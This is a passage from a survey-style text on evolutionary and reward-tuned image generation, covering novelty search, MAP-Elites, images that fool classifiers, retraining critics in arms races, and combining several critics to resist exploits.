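In a small example, an image's description is its average brightness from 0 to 100, *k* is 2, and novelty is measured only against the archive. Any image with a novelty above 5 joins the archive.

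| Brightness of images in archive | New image | Distances to two nearest | Novelty | Joins archive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 15 | 13 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | No |
| 10, 12, 15 | 60 | 45 and 48 | 46.5 | Yes |
| 10, 12, 15, 60 | 62 | 2 and 47 | 24.5 | Yes |
| 10, 12, 15, 60, 62 | 61 | 1 and 1 | 1 | No |

An image with a brightness of about 60 scored high at first, but almost nothing once the archive held two such images. The archive therefore keeps pushing the search towards images that the search hasn't tried. This also preserves some stepping stones, since a donut can be kept because it is new, even if nobody is looking for one.

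Woolley and Stanley note that novelty search solved mazes with misleading dead ends more often and more quickly than a search with an ordinary goal. A maze has a limited number of places where a robot can end up, and one of them is the exit, so a search that keeps trying new places will probably get there. But the number of possible images is so large that a search can keep finding new ones forever without reaching any that people want.

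### Noise is always new

The brightness example is flawed because a blank grey canvas with a brightness of 60 is exactly as novel as a portrait with the same brightness. A more detailed description doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each image is a grid of 28 × 28 black or white pixels, and the distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. Moving a 10 × 10 black square to another part of a white canvas changes at most 200 pixels. Two random patterns of static differ in about 392 pixels, half of the total, and almost always between 350 and 434. Static therefore counts as more novel than the moved square, and a new pattern of static will be just as novel after the archive has collected a thousand others. Nearly all of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images on this grid are static.

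So novelty is a proxy too. It stands in for being interesting or useful later, and a search can increase it by producing images that are neither.

Rob Saunders and John Gero had proposed one answer in 2001, before the term novelty search existed. They built software agents that evolved images from formulas and exchanged the images with each other. Each agent had a self-organising map, a small neural network whose units come to represent the kinds of image it has received. An image's novelty was its distance from the closest unit. Its score peaked at moderate novelty, so near copies of familiar images scored low, as did images unlike anything the agent had received before. A rule like this should penalise pure static, but a picture with static in one corner might still be moderately novel and score well.

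Another answer is to learn the distance measure. In *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) used this approach to design spaceships for arcade-style games. Their program alternated between searching for novel ships and training a network to compress the ships into short codes. The next search measured novelty by the distance between codes. Ships that differ only in details the network discards would no longer count as different. Like a learned critic, however, the learned measure may be unreliable for designs unlike those in its training set.

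Measures of interest can also fail in the opposite direction, by rewarding plain images. Auerbach (2012), in *Automated Evolution of Interesting Images*, tried to replace Picbreeder's users with Google's search by image. A candidate's fitness was the number of results Google returned for it, in the hope that interesting images would resemble others on the internet. Runs tended to end on images of a single colour, which differed between runs. Auerbach suspected that a plain colour matches any picture containing it.

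He then rewarded complexity, measured by the size of the compressed image, and got patterns that reminded him of 1960s concert posters. Random static compresses even worse than these patterns and would have scored higher, so the CPPNs' tendency towards regular shapes probably kept the search from producing it. He also combined the two scores, first by multiplying them and then by keeping images that offered different trade-offs between them. None of the methods produced images as familiar-looking as Picbreeder's, although he found the results interesting as art.

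### Keeping the best image of each kind

MAP-Elites still uses the critic's scores, but each image competes only with others in its category. The user first divides the possible images into categories. The algorithm then picks a random image from its collection, mutates it and finds the category of the result. If that category is empty, the algorithm adds the new image. Otherwise, the new image replaces the existing one only if it scores higher.

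The next table follows three categories based on brightness, with a critic that scores images from 0 to 1.

| Step | Best dark image | Best medium image | Best bright image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.7 | None |
| A mutant of the medium image is bright and scores 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A mutant of the bright image is dark and scores 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An algorithm that kept only the two highest-scoring images would have discarded the bright image that scored 0.3. Here that image survived and produced a better dark image. Such jumps between categories seem to matter a great deal in practice. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) used a related algorithm to evolve images for 14 objectives at once, keeping images that did well on different subsets of the objectives. The algorithm beat a simple single-objective search even when its collection held as few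 as 50 images, and its performance depended on parents producing offspring that won a different place in the collection from their own.

### A thousand ways to fool one classifier

Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve the images that fooled AlexNet, with AlexNet's 1,000 classes as the categories, so their experiment directly tests whether variety prevents exploits. The runs produced what they call a "tremendous diversity" of images, and AlexNet's confidence averaged 99.12% on the ones they selected to show it. Most were still unrecognisable. Evolving images for one class at a time gave the same result, so MAP-Elites didn't cause the problem.

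The images vary partly because AlexNet's confidences add up to 100%. An image can therefore score above 50% in at most one class, so filling all 1,000 classes with images that score above 50% takes 1,000 different images. But the procedure doesn't require any of them to look like its class, because AlexNet's output determines both the category and the score.

Defining the categories by another measure, such as brightness, would separate these two jobs. The scoring errors would remain, and the map might then hold dark, medium and bright images that all exploit them.

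Variety helps someone who intends to choose from the results. If one winner in 20 is recognisable, a search that keeps a single winner has a 5% chance of producing a recognisable image, while a map of 1,000 winners will contain about 50. The evolved bagels and strawberries were useful finds of this kind. But a person has to look through the map afterwards, which brings back some of the work the critic was supposed to save.

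In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented much the same combination as a route to automated creativity, under the name Innovation Engine. The long-term aim was to pair a search for variety with a network that can distinguish interesting differences from meaningless ones. The first version used MAP-Elites, CPPNs and a classifier trained on ImageNet. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) says that many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects, and also cites the award from the university art exhibition. The same kind of search had supplied the evidence that classifiers are easy to fool. Both descriptions of the images can be true if people judge them by different standards, since a jury can admire a pattern without recognising the object, such as a starfish, that the classifier labelled it as.

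Lehman and colleagues extended the method to coloured 3D objects, which they scored from six angles. An object's fitness for a class was the product of the classifier's confidences for the six views. Six confidences of 90% give a fitness of 0.53, and lowering one to 10% reduces it to 0.06, so a pattern that gets high confidence from only one side scores badly. After 2.5 million evaluations, the better of two long runs had an average confidence above 85% in 18.2% of its categories.

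The search still found things besides shape that raised the score. Several objects, including the bananas and matchsticks, appeared as many copies. Letting the background colour evolve also raised the classifier's confidence significantly. Lehman and colleagues point out that photographs of fish nearly always show water, so a classifier may accept a fish only on a blue background.

They then asked 23 people 20 questions, each of which involved ranking three images by how much they resembled a named class. The classifier had given one image a confidence above 95% for that class, another a confidence near 20%, and the third a high confidence for a different class. People generally ranked the images in the classifier's order, and when their answers were combined, the image from the other class never came first.

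This is better evidence of resemblance than an art prize, but the test was easy in two ways. The questions came only from classes where evolution had already produced confident results. People also knew the class in advance and only had to compare three pictures. Their task was much like that of participants in the fooling-image studies who did well when the alternatives were unrelated. The reported significance test separates the first two images from the third but not from each other, so it doesn't show whether raising the confidence from 20% to 95% made an object look more like its class.

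### Tens of thousands of new images, but no paintings

In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues tried to get both quality and novelty by combining a learned critic with an archive. They built on their group's 2007 system, whose critic distinguished paintings from computer-generated images. They trained a new network on 26,238 artworks by painters such as Monet, Klee and Picasso and the same number of random images from their own program. An image's fitness was the network's confidence that it belonged with the artworks.

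They didn't use novelty alone, because earlier tests had shown how hard it was to find suitable images in such a large space. Instead, each run switched between two modes:

1. If fewer than 5 of the 100 images in a generation had a fitness above 0.5, selection used fitness only.
2. If more than 15 did, selection used both fitness and novelty.

The archive accepted an image if its fitness was at least 0.5 and its average distance from the most similar archived images was above 0.01. The distance was 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation, which for two images *X* and *Y* is

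Σ *X*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / √(Σ *X*ᵢ² × Σ *Y*ᵢ²)

A dimmer copy of an image has a correlation of 1 with the original, so its distance is 0 and the archive rejects it. For example, a two-pixel image with values 1 and 2 has a distance of 0 from a copy with values 0.5 and 1, but 0.2 from an image with values 2 and 1.

In the first round, 30 runs produced 38,283 images that the network classified as artworks, and 30,110 of them were different enough to keep. On average, a run found its first such image in fewer than four generations. The archive prevented each run from repeating one design. However, Correia and colleagues say the images differed substantially from the human-made artworks as well as from the program's earlier output. The best images of the 30 runs were mostly dark and low in contrast, and often star-shaped or noisy. Some looked like a single flat colour until the researchers adjusted the contrast.

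Several runs also ended up with the same kind of picture, because they shared a critic but had separate archives. A common archive might have prevented this repetition, though it couldn't have made the critic more accurate.

The distance measure may have favoured noise. Two unrelated images of static, with brightness spread evenly from black to white, have a correlation of about 0.75 and therefore a distance of 0.25, which is 25 times what the archive required. Correia and colleagues chose the measure partly because it copes relatively well with noisy images. The critic may also have favoured noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

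After each round, the researchers added the new images to the program's side of the training set and retrained the network. The second round produced only 1,426 images that passed as artworks, of which 250 were different enough to keep. In the thirteenth round, 842 passed and 352 were kept, and the researchers found these images more detailed and surprising than the earlier ones. They also thought the first round's images looked like those they had bred by hand, and one of them asked why the chapter included user-guided images. These impressions come from people who built the system and picked the samples, but they suggest that a search can produce appealing abstract images even when its critic misclassifies them.

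### Rewarding variety in image generators

Reward tuning often makes a generator produce the same picture again and again, so a bonus for variety is a natural remedy. One simple version borrows the distance from novelty search:

adjusted score = score + *w* × distance to the most similar picture in the group

Suppose a generator makes three identical portraits that score 0.90 and one different portrait that scores 0.80. Flow-GRPO's formula gives the three an advantage of 0.58 each and the fourth −1.73, so training makes the unusual portrait much less likely. If the fourth is 0.5 away from the others and *w* is 0.3, its adjusted score is 0.95, while the identical portraits get no bonus and stay at 0.90. The advantages become −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the fourth, so training now favours the unusual portrait.

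The bonus does this no matter what makes the picture unusual. The fourth portrait might show an older face, or it might have stripes that the reward model doesn't detect. If it had stripes, training would reinforce them. Clark and colleagues' reward for differences had a milder version of this drawback, since it lowered the aesthetic score.

A safer rule gives the bonus only to pictures that already score well. GARDO (He and colleagues, 2025) boosts high-quality pictures that also differ from the rest. In the example, with a cutoff at the group's average score of 0.875, the fourth portrait would get no bonus, whether it was striped or just showed a face the critic scored slightly lower. The rule excludes damaged pictures only to the extent that the reward model can detect damage, and Hong and colleagues' pairs showed that some widely used models perform close to chance at this.

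A search can also add variety without changing the generator's training. *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* interrupted a generator that was gradually adapting an image to a text prompt, evolved a more varied set of images, and let the generator continue from those. The search rewarded visual differences while preserving each image's match to the prompt. Even a very simple measure of visual difference helped keep the images from becoming alike.

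When a vision-language model makes the choices, variety can come from its instructions. Earle and colleagues tried this with their personality descriptions, but some of the variety they measured came from noise. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for creativity, which is whether AI agents could develop a culture as open-ended as people's. Measuring progress towards it would require a way to tell new ideas from new patterns of noise.

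## Retraining the critic on the images that beat it

Rewarding variety leaves the critic's mistakes in place. Retraining tries to correct them by using the images that exploited the critic as new training examples. When researchers repeat the process, it becomes an arms race between the search and the critic:

1. Train the critic to tell wanted images from unwanted ones.
2. Evolve images that the critic classifies as wanted.
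3. Add those images to the unwanted examples.
4. Retrain the critic on the larger set and return to step 2.

In the two-number example, the critic accepted any image with *x* of at most 5.5, so a search could go past the paintings at *x* = 4 and end up near 1. Machado and colleagues explain that after retraining with those images as unwanted examples, the critic might accept only images with *x* between 2.5 and 5.5. An image at (4, 10) would still pass, because the critic doesn't use *y* yet. If the next search finds that image, retraining can limit *y* too.

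Step 3 often happens without a person checking the winners. If the search finds a good image, the critic then learns to reject it.

### Eleven rounds against famous paintings

Machado and colleagues ran this race in 2007. Their wanted images were 3,322 works by 14 artists, including Dalí, Klee and van Gogh, and their unwanted ones were 3,500 random images from NEvAr. The critic took 41 measurements of each image, one of six feature sets they compared. It had two outputs, *O*₁ for paintings and *O*₂ for NEvAr images, which they combined into

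fitness = 10 × [(1 + *O*₁ − *O*₂) / 2]²

The researchers counted an image as a painting if it scored above 4.9, the score for outputs of 0.7 and 0.3. A network that separates its training sets well tends to output values near 0 or 1, which would give evolution almost no intermediate scores to select on. The researchers therefore treated training errors below 0.3 as zero, so that the network could still produce those scores.

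Each of the 11 runs bred 50 images for 50 generations. After each run, all of its roughly 2,500 images went into the unwanted set, not just the winners. Every run started from the same random population, so differences between runs came from the retrained critic. The table gives the best fitness at three points in each run.

| Generation | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
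| 10 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Evolution beat the critic every time, but the critic did not get steadily harder to beat. Evolution needed four generations in the first run, more than 20 in run 5, no more than 10 in run 10, and 16 in the last run.

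An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the problem. In every round, networks of this design misclassified fewer than 1% of held-out images on average. Because some images appeared in both the training and held-out sets, Machado and colleagues also tested the first and last critics on three new collections. The table shows the share that each critic classified as paintings.

| Collection | First critic | Eleventh critic |
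|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 947 paintings from a web search | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| 278 favourites that users had bred with NEvAr | 18.0% | 10.1% |

The retrained critic was stricter with all three. It misclassified 28 of the NEvAr images as paintings, down from 50, but it also rejected 86 of the paintings from the web, up from 34.

The style of the evolved images changed from run to run. In the first run, the best images were moderately complex, because the random NEvAr images were mostly very simple or very noisy and the paintings fell in between. By the eleventh, the images had converged on particular hues and weak colours. They didn't move steadily closer to the paintings, because the critic could also accept images that resembled neither training set.

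Machado and colleagues argue that the evolved images must still converge on the paintings eventually, provided that the search and the critic can always keep up with each other. Eleven rounds are too few to test this. If each round set an upper or lower limit on one measurement, setting both limits on all 41 would take 82 rounds, and an image within those limits still might not look like a painting. The researchers mainly wanted a program that could change its own style, and they succeeded.

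### One round with a face detector

In *Improving Face Detection*, Machado and colleagues used evolved images to improve a face detector rather than to make art. They first trained the detector on 1,905 faces and 1,905 pictures without faces. In each of 30 trials, they then evolved images to make the detector mistake them for faces, added all the distinct images that succeeded to the pictures without faces, and retrained the detector once. About 23% of the evolutionary runs found no false faces. The researchers replaced any run that found fewer than 300.

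They tested the detectors on 2,166 pictures without faces from the photo site Flickr, and on 902 portraits.

| Detector | False alarms, Flickr | False alarms, portraits | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 861 | 97 | 852 |
| Average of the 30 retrained | 643 | 77.7 | 844 |
| One of the best retrained | 581 | 63 | 852 |

Retraining cut false alarms by 25% on average and caused the detectors to miss eight more of the 902 faces. Some of the retrained detectors missed no additional faces, but Machado and colleagues point out that nobody could have identified those detectors before the test.

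Retraining on the evolved images reduced the detectors' errors on ordinary pictures, which is encouraging because the evolved images were mostly abstract patterns. But the study didn't compare the evolved images with an equal number of extra photographs, and adding many non-faces of any kind might make a detector stricter. The researchers also didn't evolve new images against the retrained detectors, so the results show that the detectors got better at their normal job, but not that they became better critics for a search.

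*Evolutionary data augmentation in deep face detection* (2019) reversed the labels, adding its evolved images to the training data as faces. It made the images by recombining parts of real faces, using evolution to find combinations that exposed a neural detector's weaknesses. The retrained detectors did better than ones trained with standard ways of varying the data, a kind of comparison the 2012 study lacked.

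### Digits and photographs

For each network, Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the dataset as an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and again evolved CPPN images, this time against the new network.

The handwritten-digit experiment added 6,000 fooling images to the training data at first, then 1,000 more in each later round. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, but evolution could still produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

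On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images added as a new class cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. This worked only because the new class was about seven times as large as a normal one, and retraining with an ordinary number of fooling images didn't prevent fooling.

This drop may have happened without the network getting any better at recognising starfish. Suppose an image gets a score of 10 for starfish and 0 for each of the other 999 classes, which gives a confidence of about 96%. If the new class gets a score of 12, confidence in starfish falls to about 12%, although the starfish score hasn't changed.

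Nguyen and colleagues tested what the network had learned from the new class by showing it 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect CPPN images in general. The training data encouraged this because the fooling images came from both the last generation of each run and the first, which evolution had hardly shaped.

This is a reasonable defence for a program that sorts photographs, since CPPN images aren't photographs. Such a critic would be less useful to an artist working with CPPNs, because it rejects many of the images that people had bred and liked. The defence might also do nothing against images in another encoding, because both retraining tests used only CPPNs.

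The same shortcut may explain why retraining worked less well on the digits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can tell CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits, which are also simple shapes on a plain background.

### An evolved artist against a neural critic

Soderlund and Blair ran a much longer contest between artist and critic, using the same digits. Their artist was a short program that computed a pixel's brightness from its coordinates, and their critic was a neural network that distinguished real digits from evolved images. The critic's output, called the cost, ranged from 0% for a real digit to 100% for an evolved image.

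The first critic trained on real digits and one blank image. Evolution then searched for a program whose image had a loss below 1%, and the next round's critic trained on that image too. Each round added only one image, but most runs lasted 500 rounds. Evolution could reuse code from earlier winning programs.

In an arms race, old exploits can start working again if the critic forgets them, so Soderlund and Blair compared critics that trained on all earlier winners with critics that trained on only the last ten. They ran ten races of each kind, restarting the critic from random weights every round. They then had the final critics score late images from other races, which those critics had not seen before.

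| Final critic trained on | Average cost of images from races with the last ten winners | Average cost of images from races with all winners |
|---|---|---|
| Last ten winners | 45% | 2% |
| All winners | 99% | 62% |

A critic trained on only the most recent winners mistook images from the longer-memory races for real digits almost every time. Keeping every winner in the training set produced better critics and images that were harder to reject. A critic's weights can also retain some of what it learned from earlier winners. Critics that trained on only the last ten winners but kept their weights from round to round gave the same difficult images an average penalty of 35%, compared with 2% when the weights weren't kept.

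Many of the images looked like digits, and those with the lowest average cost across the final critics tended to be the most realistic. Soderlund and Blair suggest that their images differed from the earlier fooling images because their system favoured short programs. Their critic also had a different task, distinguishing real digits from other images rather than identifying which digit an image showed. No experiment tested these two explanations separately, and the published examples are a selection.

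In *Adversarial evolution and deep learning*, Blair replaced the digits with photographs of ten landmarks, using between 8 and 45 of each. After 600 to 1,000 rounds, evolution could still beat the critic with images that, like the starfish without arms, had plenty of the right features but lacked others. Some images had the landscape around the Sydney Opera House or the Taj Mahal but no building, and one showed an upside-down Eiffel Tower. Blair welcomed the results as abstract art, because people can often tell what an image refers to.

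These systems are closely related to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, introduced in 2014. Blair credits Machado, Romero and Manaris with the earlier idea of a competition between an image maker and an adaptive critic. In a GAN, the image maker is a neural network too, and it learns from the critic's gradient. Once trained, it can turn different random numbers into many different pictures, whereas an evolved program makes just one. GAN pictures are far more realistic, but the generator and its training contribute to that as well as the critic.

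### A second critic built from 200 images

Hong and colleagues found that existing reward models often missed duplicated limbs and other damage, so they built a critic to detect it. They needed only about 200 generated images, some clean and some visibly damaged. They improved the question they asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rather than retraining a network's weights.

They started with a one-line question about unrealistic artefacts. A program collected images that the model had judged wrongly, used them to write revised questions, and kept the versions that worked best. One final version lists irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

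ArtifactReward = *p*(no) / [*p*(yes) + *p*(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the image scores 0.75. On the 202 pairs described earlier, this critic preferred the undamaged picture 161 times and tied twice, for a rate of 0.80. The best existing reward model had reached 0.68.

Hong and colleagues then tuned Janus-Pro on each of their original rewards together with ArtifactReward. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for realism.

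| Original reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Realism improved in every case. Tuning the large generator on HPS alone had lowered its overall benchmark score from 0.469 to 0.451, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.488. If GPT-4o's ratings reflect true quality, this removed the one clear case of reward hacking among the six runs. The generator still matched its prompts slightly less well than before tuning, at 0.426 compared with 0.434.

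With HPS, the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small generator and from 0.65 to 0.58 for the large one. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, so part of the drop may come from removing the exploit. With Grounding DINO, which doesn't reward bright colours, the aesthetic score rose for both generators.

ArtifactReward repairs a known weakness, but it stays fixed during tuning, so longer tuning might expose a weakness in it too. Developers can add similar checks as they notice new problems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one to penalise garbled text that the prompt didn't ask for. It compares the tuned generator's picture with the original generator's for the same prompt, to detect gradual changes that are hard to judge from one picture.

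### Updating the reward model during tuning

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied the full arms race to reward tuning. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and compared its pictures with reference pictures that another generator, Qwen-Image, made from the same prompts. Whenever the tuned generator's average score passed that of the references, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the new pictures lower.

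The tuned generator reached 22.78 on PickScore, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO and well above the starting score of 21.70. Twelve expert evaluators preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO. So the generator kept almost all of the gain in score with much less of the damage. Its pictures were more attractive than the untuned generator's, but their image quality was still lower.

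Mao and colleagues got better results when they replaced PickScore with a small classifier built on DINO, a network that had learned to represent images without human labels. They trained the classifier to tell the reference pictures from the generator's, with ten classifier training steps between each of the generator's. Evaluators preferred the tuned generator's pictures to the untuned generator's on beauty 72.4% of the time, and image quality and the match to the prompt also improved.

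Training against the changing critic did more than teach the generator to copy Qwen-Image, the model that made the references. When Mao and colleagues trained the generator to copy the references directly, evaluators preferred the adversarial version more than 70% of the time for both beauty and quality.

### What the critic learns to tell apart

Some of the difference between these successes and failures comes from how the critics were tested. The face detectors improved on ordinary pictures but were never tested against a second search. Every time a new search was run against the retrained painting critics and digit networks, it found images that fooled them.

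How well a critic withstands a new search depends heavily on its two sets of training images. The critic tends to learn whatever difference separates the sets most easily, even if it has nothing to do with quality. The ImageNet network could reject fooling images by recognising the look of CPPN-generated images. ArtifactReward had no such shortcut, because its clean and damaged pictures both came from image generators.

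Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe the same problem in video. A critic that trains only on real and generated videos may learn to detect "realness" from tiny traces that viewers wouldn't notice. They therefore added a third group, real videos of poor quality, such as ones with little or unsteady movement. The critic had to score good real videos above both bad real videos and generated ones.

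Su and colleagues also found that updating the critic isn't enough. With a fixed critic, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while a measure of movement fell from 68 to 28. Updating the critic seemed to solve this at first, but the videos later became almost still. They then changed the generator's goal. In CoRe, a generated video gets no further reward once it scores as high as a real one for the same prompt, and another training term keeps its features close to the real video's.

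| Critic | Step | Movement | Image quality | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before tuning | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Updated, no upper target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Updated, no upper target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

CoRe avoided the collapse, but its gain in average score over the untuned generator came entirely from more movement. The other five measures fell by about half a point on average. The comparison supports the new goal and the extra training term, but it doesn't test how much the bad real videos helped. *SHIFT* (2026), another video method, also pairs a changing critic with further training that keeps the generator stable.

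The upper target matters because a critic that separates two groups often gives its highest scores far beyond the wanted one, as the painting example showed at *x* = 0. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, avoid this by using the critic to correct proportions. An ideal critic's score is

reward = log [*q*(image) / *p*(image)]

where *q* is the probability of the image among real ones and *p* is its probability from the original generator. Suppose close-up portraits make up 3% of real images but only 1% of generated ones. Their reward is log 3, or about 1.1. With a KL penalty of the right strength, the best generator multiplies its original share by *e* to the power of the reward, and 1% × *e*^1.1 is 3%. Making even more portraits would cost more in the penalty than it gained in reward.

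A real critic only estimates this ratio, and it could still base its estimate on irrelevant traces. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore gave their critic only the features of a pretrained network, which mostly reflect visible content. They trained the critic once and didn't update it. For a generator called SiT, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62.

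This kind of critic can train a generator to reproduce only what its example images contain, so it can make hands look real but can't train the generator to make the pictures people like best. The researchers later also tuned the corrected generator on human preferences. At the same loss of fidelity, it reached higher preference scores than a generator without the correction, and its images showed less oversaturation and excess brightness.

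## Using several critics at once

Retraining corrects a critic's mistakes after a search has found them. Another approach is to score every image with several critics from the start, so that an exploit has to work on all of them. How much this helps depends on how far the critics' errors overlap. Suppose each of three critics wrongly gives top marks to 1% of poor images. If their errors are independent, one poor image in a million gets top marks from all three. If they all make the same errors, the figure is one in 100, the same as with a single critic.

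These figures apply to images picked at random. A search guided by all three critics moves towards images that fool all of them, so it may find such images even if they are rare.

### Mean, minimum and Pareto selection

The search also needs a rule for choosing images based on all the critics' scores. It can use the mean or minimum score, or keep the scores separate and use Pareto selection, which favours images that no other image dominates. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high with every critic and higher with at least one. The scores in this table are made up.

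| Image | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Mean | Minimum | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good picture | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | No |
| Dull picture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | Yes, by the good picture |
| Exploit that fools A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 | No |

Selecting by mean score favors the exploit, because its two perfect scores make up for the low one, while selecting by minimum score favors the good picture. Pareto selection keeps both, since each scores higher than the other with at least one critic. None of these rules helps against an error that all three critics share. An exploit that scored 0.8 with every critic would have the highest mean and the highest minimum, and it would dominate the good picture.

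Taking the minimum also has a drawback, because one critic's low score can override the others' high ones. A good watercolour that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 would lose to the dull picture.

Both the mean and the minimum also require comparable scores, which reward models trained on comparisons don't automatically provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain the problem for language models in *Helping or Herding?*. Comparisons only teach a reward model how much better one answer to a prompt is than another. A reward model could add 10 to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. The mean would still rank the answers in the same order, but that model's scores would no longer affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the scores centred near zero.

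Pareto selection avoids this problem because it only compares scores from the same critic. Ross and colleagues chose it for their bell-curve and palette scores because they thought the weights in a sum were usually arbitrary and could bias the search. When images ranked equally, their program favoured those whose scores differed most from the others', to keep the population varied.

Pareto selection gets less selective as the number of critics grows. Among 1,000 images with two independent scores, seven or eight would be undominated on average. With four independent scores, the number used in Ross and colleagues' main experiment, the average would be about 76. An image can also survive with a poor score. One of their pictures came fairly close to three of its targets, but the mean of its bell curve was 1.8 instead of the target 3.75. They describe this mix of strong and weak scores as typical.

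The combination still helped, because the palette score penalised the narrow range of colours that evolution had settled on with the bell curve alone.

### How often fooling images carry over

Nguyen and colleagues measured the overlap between neural networks by evolving CPPN images against one network and showing them to another. In some tests, the two networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. In others, they compared AlexNet with GoogLeNet, a more accurate network with a different design. The last column gives the share of matches expected if the second network picked labels at random.

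| Evolved against | Shown to | Same label | Same label, both at least 99% confident | Chance of same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Retrained copy | 46.0% | 27.3% | 10% |
| AlexNet | Retrained copy | 64.4% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | – | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | – | 0.1% |

The networks shared many errors, but far fewer when their designs differed. The evolved images also exploited quirks of the network that had guided their evolution. When the two copies of AlexNet agreed on a label, that network was the more confident one 96.6% of the time.

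Requiring a second copy of AlexNet to be 99% confident as well could therefore reject most of these images. But it would also reject most real photographs, since AlexNet's median confidence in those was 60.3%.

These tests probably understate the danger, because the images were evolved to fool only one network. Nguyen and colleagues then used the mean confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variation on AlexNet) as the fitness. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with a mean confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median confidence was 65.2%.

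Those 231 images fooled all three networks, because confidence can't exceed 100% and a mean of 90% therefore requires at least 70% from each. The median is harder to interpret. If AlexNet and CaffeNet were each 98% confident and GoogLeNet was at zero, the mean would be about 65%. Many of the other images may therefore have fooled only the two similar networks. The lowest of the three confidence scores would have shown this.

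Evolution against AlexNet alone had reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The three-network critic was apparently harder to fool, although the shorter run may explain part of the difference.

### Critics that measure different things

If similar critics share errors, it should help to combine critics that rely on different information. The 2007 contest between evolution and a painting critic provides some evidence. Machado and colleagues trained networks on six sets of measurements but used only one set, with 41 measurements, to guide evolution. After 11 runs, they retrained all six kinds of network with the evolved images added. The table shows the average share of held-out images that each kind misclassified.

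| Measurements | Colour information | Measures regions separately? | Errors before the first run | Errors after 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, used to guide evolution | Hue, saturation, brightness | No | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 31 | Saturation, brightness | No | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| 18 | Brightness | No | 1.60% | 2.38% |
| 246 | Hue, saturation, brightness | Yes | 0.48% | 0.41% |
| 186 | Saturation, brightness | Yes | 0.83% | 0.53% |
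| 108 | Brightness | Yes | 1.66% | 1.48% |

In the sets of 31 and 18, evolution had been rewarded for making every measurement look like a painting's, and the networks using either set did significantly worse afterwards. The three larger sets also include separate measurements of the four quarters and the centre of each picture. Evolution had not been rewarded for making these extra measurements look like a painting's, and the networks that used them did about as well as before or better.

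This suggests that a second critic with different measurements could catch images evolved against the first. Machado and colleagues didn't try evolving images against both critics, so we don't know what would happen in that case. The two columns of errors also come from different held-out images, because the collection had grown.

### A second face detector as a check

A second critic can also check the results of a search without guiding it. In *Improving Haar Cascade Classifiers Through the Synthesis of New Training Examples*, Correia, Machado and Romero (2012) used one to choose images for retraining a face detector. Some evolved images do look like faces, and labelling those as non-faces could teach the detector to miss real ones. The researchers therefore tried adding an image only if the original detector accepted it and a second detector, FDLib, rejected it.

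They pooled the images from 30 evolutionary runs, removed duplicates and tested the retrained detectors on photographs containing 1,213 faces in total.

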